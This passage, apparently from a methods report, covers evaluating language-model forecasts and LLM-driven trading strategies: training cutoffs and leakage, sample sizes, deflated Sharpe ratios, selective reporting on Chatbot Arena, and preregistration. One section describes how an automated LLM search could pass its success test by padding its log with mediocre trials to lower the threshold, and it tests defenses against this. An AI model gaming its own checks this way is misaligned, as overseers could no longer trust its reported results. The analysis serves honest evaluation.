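Paleka and colleagues consider a buffer of a few months after a model's stated cutoff prudent. A stricter rule is to use only events and documents from after the model's release. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a three-month buffer would have allowed questions from February 2024 onward, about six months earlier than the stricter rule.

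That difference has nearly disappeared for some current models. The late October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* appears to give June 2026 as the cutoff for all four models it lists. Anthropic released two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in September. A three-month buffer after the June cutoff would start the test at the beginning of October, so the release rule excludes no more questions than the buffer, and it doesn't depend on the stated cutoff. In early December 2026, either rule leaves two or three months of questions.

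Each model has its own clean period. Jia's measured cutoffs for 12 models ranged from December 2023 to October 2025, so a single start date in early 2025 would have been clean for some and contaminated for others. In one test, Jia removed the dates from economic data and had models work them out. One model correctly dated 11 of 16 supposedly post-cutoff months, but its measured cutoff fell in the middle of that period, and it got only three of the eight months after that cutoff right. To compare several models on the same questions, a tester has to wait for the newest one's release, which shortens the clean period further.

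### Keeping the questions secret

The word "embargo" can also mean holding back information until an agreed date, as LiveBench's maintainers do with each new batch of questions. That kind of embargo can keep the questions and their answer key out of training data, but not reports of the events the questions cover. A model that has never seen a secret question about who won an election in 2024 has probably still read the result.

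Unlike secrecy, a gap in time protects a question even when its answer is public. A model can't have trained on news of an event that happened after its release, though its successor may have. Secrecy matters most for questions whose answers have no date, such as mathematics problems, because a model trained later could learn the solutions from the published test.

Running a secret test on a developer's service reveals the questions to the developer. Anthropic says its training data may include material that users have explicitly permitted it to use, so a tester should at least withhold that permission.

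### The price in years and questions

A short clean period makes it hard to distinguish skill from luck. In finance, the usual check is the t-statistic, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the length of the test. If returns in different periods are independent, then roughly:

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

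By convention, a t-statistic above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, about twice the US stock market's, needs 1.96² = 3.84 years to reach that level on average, and would still fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the strategy needs 2.8² = 7.84 years. Recording returns daily instead of yearly doesn't shorten these periods, because the ratio for a single day is correspondingly smaller. In a clean period of three months, the strategy's expected t-statistic is only 0.5.

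Suppose two models each get about 70% right on questions with right and wrong answers, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points. The difference must be at least 2.8 times its standard error, so the standard error can be at most 0.03 / 2.8 = 0.0107. The score on a single question has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If each model answers its own set of n questions, the variance of the difference between their average scores is 0.42/n, so n must be about 0.42 / 0.0107², or 3,700 questions per model.

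Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analyzing the difference in their scores on each one. The difference is zero when both are right or both are wrong, so nearly all the variance comes from questions that only one model gets right. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, only one model is right on about 21% of the questions, and about 1,800 questions are enough. If that share is only 10%, about 870 are enough. *evalci* (2026) describes software that calculates how many questions a test needs and can account for this correlation.

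Asking each question several times can help too, because a model's answers vary. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Forecasting questions benefit less, because each event happens only once and repeated answers don't reduce the variance due to its outcome.

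These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. To bring it back down to the original figure, a tester would need about nine times as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical standard errors in language model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

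When questions come in groups of equal size, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between score differences within a group. If the 1,800 paired questions came in groups of ten about the same event, and r were 0.2, the factor would be 2.8 and the tester would need about 5,000 questions.

Prediction markets provide a limited supply of usable questions. In each month from July 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some were personal, such as "Will I lift weights today?" Filtering out questions with few forecasters removes many of these, but Paleka and colleagues found that it also removes many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve quickly. A test limited to a short clean period needs questions that resolve quickly, and success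 on them may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a year ahead.

### When many questions depend on one event

In September 2024, the answers to many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners, but one who wanted to top a ranking could have assumed one candidate would win and answered every question accordingly.

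Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. Every event in the test has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. Nobody sees the coin, so the honest forecast for each event is 1/2. The table gives the expected Brier scores.

| Forecast for every event | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
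| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never comes first on a long test if others have bet each way. Adding questions makes this worse, because it removes the random variation that might have let the honest forecaster win, while all the answers still depend on one toss. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues have no evidence that language models do this deliberately, but a model that happens to be overconfident in the right direction gets the same advantage.

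They propose testing over several separate periods and moving the as-of date each time, so that the result of the 2024 election is unknown in only one of them. This requires a long clean stretch of time, which a recent model doesn't have.

### Trading strategies tested over twenty years

Published tests of trading strategies based on language models have often been very short. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists one that covered three stocks for three months and two that covered five or six stocks for six months. FinMem, a system that makes daily trading decisions, had a reported Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla shares in one of the six-month tests, which ran from October 2022 to April 2023. Over about half a year, that ratio gives a t-statistic of only 1.9, before any correction for picking the best of several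 stocks.

Li and colleagues built a testing framework called FINSABER, which covers 2004 to 2024, draws stocks from the S&P 500's membership at the time, and includes companies that were later delisted. They first reran FinMem on the same six months as the original study, which had reported a 62% gain on Tesla. The rerun gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o.

Over the longer period, buying and holding five stocks picked at random in each test window had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with −0.25 for FinMem and 0.09 for FinAgent, another system based on a language model. With stocks chosen for their strong recent returns, the ratios were 0.38 for buying and holding, 0.03 for FinMem and 0.10 for FinAgent. Both systems took too little risk when the market rose and lost too much when it fell. Buying and holding was significantly better than either system under all three selection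 rules that Li and colleagues tested, although the p-values may be too small if the tests treat stocks from the same year as independent.

FINSABER can test strategies over twenty years because it doesn't require the test period to come after the model's training data. Models such as GPT-4o may have trained on text about nearly the whole period. Li and colleagues argue that any leakage would have favored the language models and so can't explain their poor results. They are probably right, but memorized text can also mislead a model. If the systems had beaten the market, the same leakage would have made the result hard to believe. A clean test of a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have to run for almost four years after the model's release, and by then few people would still be using that model.

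## How should the best of many results be discounted?

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs almost four years of data to look statistically significant if it is the only one the analyst tested. An analyst who tests a hundred worthless strategies and reports the best can show an equally good result much sooner. Deflation corrects for this by comparing the best result with what the best of that many worthless strategies would reach by chance.

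### Why the best of many worthless strategies looks good

Suppose an analyst backtests ten unrelated strategies on one year of data, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured ratios still vary around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1. The chance that all ten are negative is less than one in a thousand, so the best one nearly always looks profitable.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate how good it looks on average:

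expected best ≈ σ × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(e × N))]

N is the number of independent trials, and σ is the standard deviation of their measured ratios. The function z(p) gives the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so z(0.975) is 1.96. The constant e is about 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. For ten trials on one year of data, σ is 1 and the two z values are 1.28 and 1.79. The expected best ratio is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57, about three times the US stock market's long-run ratio.

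More years of data reduce σ, which is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

| Independent worthless trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

Bailey and colleagues use this to limit how many strategies an analyst should try. An analyst with five years of data who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect to find one with a ratio of at least 1, even if none has any skill. Investors can rarely apply the limit, because analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried.

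### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A worthless strategy can also beat the expected best by luck. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, therefore compare the winner's lead over that threshold with the uncertainty in its measured ratio:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

- SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio per period, such as per day.
- SR₀ is the expected best from the earlier formula, in the same units, with σ estimated from the spread of all the trials' ratios.
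- T is the number of returns.
- s is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when extreme losses are more common than extreme gains.
- k is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.
- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability.

Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability. It is roughly the chance that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of only SR₀ would have had a lower measured ratio than the winner. Analysts usually ask for at least 0.95.

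Suppose the best of 45 independent rules has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns, so T is 1,260. If the rules' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.447, the threshold is 1.0. Dividing 1.5 and 1.0 by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, gives daily ratios of 0.0945 and 0.0630. With normally distributed returns, the expression in brackets is about 1.12 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.87, which isn't enough. The best rule would have needed an annual ratio of about 1.74. If the analyst had tried only this one rule, the threshold would have been zero and the probability above 0.999.

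Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, calculate the discount from p-values. If a worthless strategy has probability p of doing as well as the one observed, at least one of N independent worthless strategies will do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. In their example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008, which rises to 0.15 after 200 trials. They therefore discount the ratio to 0.32, which would have a p-value of 0.15 if the strategy had been tested alone.

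Many investors halve any backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu call this a serious mistake because it discounts the strongest results too much and the marginal ones too little. The right discount also depends on which errors matter most. In one of their examples, five of six strategies look significant when tested one at a time. Corrections that guard against even a single false discovery keep one or two of the five, while a correction that limits the share of discoveries that are false keeps four.

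### Would the same choice have worked on other data?

The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often a search's winner turns out to be a poor choice on data that played no part in choosing it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate it in four steps:

1. Record the returns of every trial and cut the test period into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
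2. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy that did best on them.
3. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks, of which there are 12,870 with 16 blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median.

In an invented example, an analyst has three strategies and four blocks, which can be split in six ways. The table shows profits in thousands of dollars.

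| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 10 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Z | −2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

X has the highest total, but only because of block A. X wins on each of the three pairs of blocks that include A, then comes last on the other two blocks. Z wins on C and D, then comes last on A and B. Y wins on the remaining two pairs and comes second on the blocks left out. The winner therefore ranks below the median in four of six splits, and the probability of overfitting is 67%.

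Bailey and colleagues estimate a 74% probability of overfitting for one set of trials and about 4% for a real investment strategy. They prefer their method to the common practice of holding back some data for a final check, because analysts often already know how markets moved in the held-back years and because the check doesn't account for the number of trials. The objection about the number of trials holds only if analysts look at the held-back data more than once. If an analyst picks a winner without seeing those data and tests only the winner on them, the result needs no discount.

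The economist Halbert White's Reality Check also uses the returns of every trial. It first shifts each strategy's average advantage over a benchmark, such as the market, to zero. It then builds thousands of alternative histories by drawing stretches of days at random from the real one, and records the best strategy's advantage in each. If the real winner's advantage is larger than the best strategy's in 95% of these histories, luck is an unlikely explanation. Each history uses the same days for every strategy, so near-copies still rise and fall together, and the method accounts for their similarity.

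### Hundreds of published factors

The trials behind a result may have been run by an entire profession. Financial economists look for factors, such as company size, that explain why some shares earn more than others, and they mostly use the same few decades of American data. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 factors in 313 papers. If all 316 had been worthless and independent, about 14 would still have had t-statistics above 2.0 or below -2.0, the usual cutoffs.

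Harvey and colleagues recommend requiring a t-statistic above 3.0 for a new factor. At that level, fewer than one of the 316 factors they counted would be expected to pass by chance. The true number of trials is larger and unknown, because researchers seldom publish factors that fail. They would accept a somewhat lower hurdle, though still above 2.0, for a factor derived from theory. They conclude that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false.

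Later replications have reproduced more of the published factors. Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt a large collection of them and reproduced nearly all the results that had been clearly significant in the original papers. This is good evidence against widespread errors in data or code, but weak evidence against lucky selection, because a factor that did well by luck from 1963 to 1990 will look just as good when somebody repeats the calculation on the same years.

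Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) have a better answer to the objection that factors were found by luck, because they also tested them in other countries, where the original researchers had mostly not looked. They found that most factors held up. Their statistical model treats related factors as evidence for one another, so many similar successes strengthen the case for each, whereas Harvey and colleagues would count those successes as further trials and raise the hurdle.

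McLean and Pontiff found that factors' returns fell after publication, which could happen because the original results were partly luck or because investors started trading on them. This supports a middle position. A hurdle of 3.0 makes sense for an isolated discovery from an unknown number of attempts, but it is probably too strict for a factor that has already worked in many countries.

### The best of 27 model variants

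The same formula applies to language model benchmarks. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and their errors are independent, the best score will, on average, be about two standard errors above the true accuracy. The developer could report 74%, of which 4 points are due to chance.

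In practice the gain is smaller, because the variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, suggests a simple model for related trading strategies, in which every pair has the same correlation, ρ. For benchmark scores, this means part of the luck is shared, as when an easy set of questions raises all 27 scores equally. Only the rest of the luck, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error, can help one variant beat the others. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain falls from 4 points to about 2, and with 0.9 it falls to 1.3.

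When variants also differ in real quality, subtracting the full expected gain may be too harsh. Pav compared several ways to estimate the true Sharpe ratio of a winning strategy. The James–Stein estimator was the most accurate in many realistic simulations. It moves the winner's score toward the average of all the trials, and moves it further when more of the spread between them is noise. Suppose 27 variants average 70%, the best scores 76%, and noise accounts for half the variance in the scores. The estimate of the winner's true accuracy is then about 73%, whereas subtracting the full expected gain of 4 points would give 72%. The estimator did less well when the strategies fell into two distinct groups, good and bad.

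### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could test many unreleased variants on the site and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

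Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute to a score. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants.

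LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the scores varied. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it shrank toward zero as new votes arrived.

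The expected-maximum formula explains much of the disagreement. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 26. With thousands of votes per variant, noise would not produce the larger spread, so most of it would have to reflect real differences in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that appears to come from the operator, argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best variant, and that only the part of that variant's score due to luck is a bias.

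That is right about the winner's score, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking is fair. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with the weaker group of models came out ahead because it could test several and choose among them, while its rival had to submit one without testing. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

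New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because the developer didn't use them to choose the winner. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still allows multiple private variants and treats their scores as preliminary until there are "enough fresh votes". If the site combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, about half of an 11-point bias remains. Discarding the old votes would remove the whole bias immediately.

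Each extra variant tested privately can also bring its developer more of the users' prompts, an advantage that new votes don't remove. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

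### When reusing a test does little harm

Researchers have reused some tests for years without much damage. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking hardly changed, and the newer models kept their advantage. If the newer models had improved by fitting the old test, they should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were somewhat harder.

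Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants there see their score on one part of the test data each time they submit, but the final ranking uses another part, on which scores stay hidden until the end. The two scores usually agreed closely, so repeated submissions had caused little overfitting.

Both studies examined people who adjusted their models after seeing overall scores, often on large tests. On a test of 50,000 images, the standard error for a model with 75% accuracy is only about 0.2 points, so the best of 27 independent variants would gain about 0.4 points by chance. The findings are less reassuring for a 500-question test on which the leading models are 2 points apart. The studies also don't cover models whose training data contained the answers, or developers who hide all but their best score.

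A test's owner can also limit what each submission reveals. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the hidden score with random noise added. The system stops answering after it has given out a set number of these noisy scores.

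The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, does something similar for leaderboards. It publishes a contestant's new score only if that score beats their previous best by at least a fixed step. If the step is 1 point and the best score so far is 70%, a submission that scores 70.4% leaves the leaderboard unchanged, so the contestant can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. This makes it hard to climb the leaderboard by accumulating small gains that are due to chance. Both methods require the owner to keep the test data secret, so they can't protect a benchmark whose answers are already public.

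### Logging every trial of an automated search

Deflation depends on an accurate count of trials, which people seldom keep. A program that searches for strategies runs many more trials but can record each one automatically. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) built a system in which a language model assembles trading strategies from a list of approved components. The same program backtests and logs every valid strategy.

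OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for a group of 453 large American stocks, using results from 2017 to 2021, which brought the log to 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the stocks. After 102 trials, however, the threshold was 1.21 and the deflated Sharpe ratio was only 0.86. On data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, while buying and holding had 0.60. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did no better in the same experiment, and the Sharpe ratio of its best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

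The probability of backtest overfitting for the GPT-4.1 search was 1%. The winner kept its high rank in the other half of the data because most other strategies were worse, so a low probability of overfitting doesn't mean a strategy will make money.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, kept a similar log while testing whether language models can predict share prices from company news. They could add entries to the log but not change or delete any, and the number of entries set the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio. They chose their models and settings on data from 2025, then looked once at results for January to July 2026. The correlation between their own model's forecasts and the day's price movements fell from 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.020 in those months. Some trading rules picked on the 2025 data had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8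 on that data but failed in 2026. None of the strategies planned in advance passed the deflated threshold after trading costs.

### How a search can lower its own threshold

A search program that uses the deflated threshold to decide when it has succeeded can lower the threshold instead of finding a better strategy. The threshold is the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of trials. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, proves that adding a mediocre trial usually lowers the threshold, because it reduces the spread by a larger proportion than it raises the factor.

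Suppose a search has run 50 trials whose ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The factor is 2.28, so the threshold is 1.14, and a strategy with a ratio of 1.05 fails. Adding 30 strategies that all score exactly the average raises the factor to 2.45 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.39. The threshold falls to about 0.97, so the strategy with a ratio of 1.05 now passes.

Gençay tested two defenses by inserting 30 such trials into 12 recorded searches. Without a defense, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never go down prevented it.

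It is less clear whether language models would discover this trick themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not. With a threshold that could never fall, the share was 64%. These are medians of only three searches each, so the differences may be due to chance.

Near-copies also make the number of trials hard to interpret. By one measure, about 100 trials in these searches contained only six to eight independent ones, so the full count sets the threshold too high. Gençay still uses the full count during the search and reports the smaller number afterwards, because a program could otherwise lower the threshold by producing more copies.

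With the threshold in place, 36 of 37 searches ended without an approved strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. None of the selected strategies had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero on later data, so the rejections look justified. But Gençay did not include a strategy known to work, so the experiment can't show how often the threshold would reject a good one.

### Why a leak survives deflation

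Deflation corrects for selection but not for leakage, because a leak raises a strategy's score on all the contaminated data, so the score looks like skill. Gençay demonstrated this with a strategy that had access to the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the data used for the search and 51.5 on the later data, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible. Counting more trials would hardly have helped, since the expected best of even a million worthless strategies is only about five standard deviations above zero.

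Leaks in language model tests are usually less obvious. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, but it has memorized enough answers to score 80% on a 500-question test. If the developer tested only this model, the discount is zero. If it was the best of 27 independent variants, the discount is about 4 points, which leaves a score of about 76%, still above the true accuracy.

Searching over prompts can even make a leak worse. If some prompts bring out remembered answers, they score higher, and a developer who picks the best prompt will tend to pick one of those. A complete log would record how many prompts the developer tried, but not why the best one scored highest.

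Dehkordi and colleagues faced this problem too. All the models they tested came out after July 2026, so any of them might have trained on reports of the outcomes. The researchers had hidden the companies' names, but the commercial models could still pick the right company from four in the same industry 62% to 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 28%. If a strategy based on those models had passed the deflated threshold, memory could still have explained the result.

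## What does preregistered prospective validation add?

A language model can't have memorized an event that hasn't happened yet. In prospective validation, the tester therefore freezes a model, records its predictions, and waits for the outcomes.

Even when no forecast contains a leaked outcome, the outcomes can influence the analysis. Suppose a team asks four models 200 questions about the next three months, using five different prompts for each model. Once the answers are known, the team could report only the best of the 20 sets of forecasts, drop the questions about sport, or replace the Brier score with the share of correct answers. Preregistration prevents this if the team publishes its choices before anyone knows the answers and then keeps to them. It does not prevent leakage. A team could register a plan to test a model on questions from 2024, follow the plan exactly, and still get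 an inflated score because the model had trained on text from 2025.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Clinical trials were prospective long before researchers had to register them, so they offer some evidence on what registration adds. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and artery disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

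None of the earlier trials was registered in advance, and seven of the 30 articles didn't say which outcome was the main one. All 25 later trials named their main outcome in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication. Twelve of them found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

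Registration became standard at about the same time as other changes that could have contributed to the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The later trials also measured deaths and heart attacks more often, and blood pressure or the width of arteries less often. This shift explains little of the drop, however, because among trials whose main outcome was death or a disease event, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 after.

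The timing of the registrations is a bigger problem for the argument. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they can't have registered at the start. Registering a plan midway still restrains researchers who haven't seen any results, but researchers who registered before publication may have already seen some. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their data can't establish that registration caused the drop.

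### Late registration and weak effects

Many trials are registered late or never. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require registration before the first patient enrolled, and US law has required registration for many trials since 2007. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018), a review that had no registered plan of its own, combined 40 studies that had checked 8,773 published trials. About 53% of the trials were registered. In the studies that also checked dates, only 20% of trials were registered on time, and about two thirds of those registered were late. The share of trials registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

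In psychology, even studies with a recognized preregistration don't always report fewer positive results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that had no preregistration. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. But the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116, and more of them had calculated how large a sample they needed (55% compared with 23%).

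Three earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results with preregistration. The largest difference, 44% against 96%, came from registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data. This also removes the incentive to find a positive result, since null results get published too. van den Akker and colleagues left registered reports out, and they counted almost every result in the ordinary studies, including minor ones that researchers had little reason to manipulate. Their finding therefore doesn't show that preregistration is useless, but it does suggest that unless somebody compares the article with the plan, a preregistration badge is weak evidence that the results didn't shape the analysis.

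### The second Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, after outside researchers had found that the first performed much worse than the company reported. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, using the scores it produced as patients came in. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 encounters, or 3.3%. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients.

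The table gives the AUROC for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and then for those made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The threshold is the score, out of 100, at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | AUROC before first order | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
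| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

These AUROCs roughly match or exceed the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. They fall by no more than 0.03 when only predictions made before the first order count, so the new version doesn't just repeat what doctors already suspect. The first version, scored on the same encounters, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site.

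Most alerts were still false, because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, the model flagged about 1,100 patients with sepsis and more than 4,000 without it. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

The differences between sites matter to any hospital considering the model. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 when it needed Michigan's 14 would miss many more cases. Wong and colleagues set each threshold using the test's outcomes, but a hospital has to choose one beforehand. The model did better at sites where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and such cases are easier to predict. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers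 the model unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Silent running

A prediction that people act on can change the outcome it predicts. In silent running, the software computes predictions that nobody treating the patients sees. After the switch to the new sepsis model, the old one ran silently at all four health systems, but the new one did not, because its scores triggered the alerts.

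This could have made the new model look better than it was. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a false alert leads a doctor to order both, a patient with some other cause of organ failure may meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. An alert can also lead to treatment so early that the patient never meets the criteria, and it then counts as false. Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

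Most live tests of language model forecasts are silent in practice, since a forecast on a leaderboard is unlikely to change an election or an inflation figure. Medical advice, however, is meant to change what people do. Silent running can show whether the advice is accurate, but not whether patients do better when staff receive it.

### Registered trials of language models in medicine

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a registered trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the model and 2.0% of the other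 patients.

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result depends on the adjustment, which is a good reason to choose the adjustment before seeing the data. The model clearly improved the clinicians' written records. For example, the odds that reviewers judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported a success, as could the 12 heart trials that found a benefit on a measure other than their main outcome.

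*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK had to work out what might be wrong in ten invented medical scenarios. On their own, the three language models tested named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and people who used a web search or any other method they chose did better. Leakage can't explain this gap, because both figures come from the same models and scenarios. The models' high scores didn't carry over to conversations in which people left out symptoms or ignored good suggestions.

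### Collecting forecasts before the answers exist

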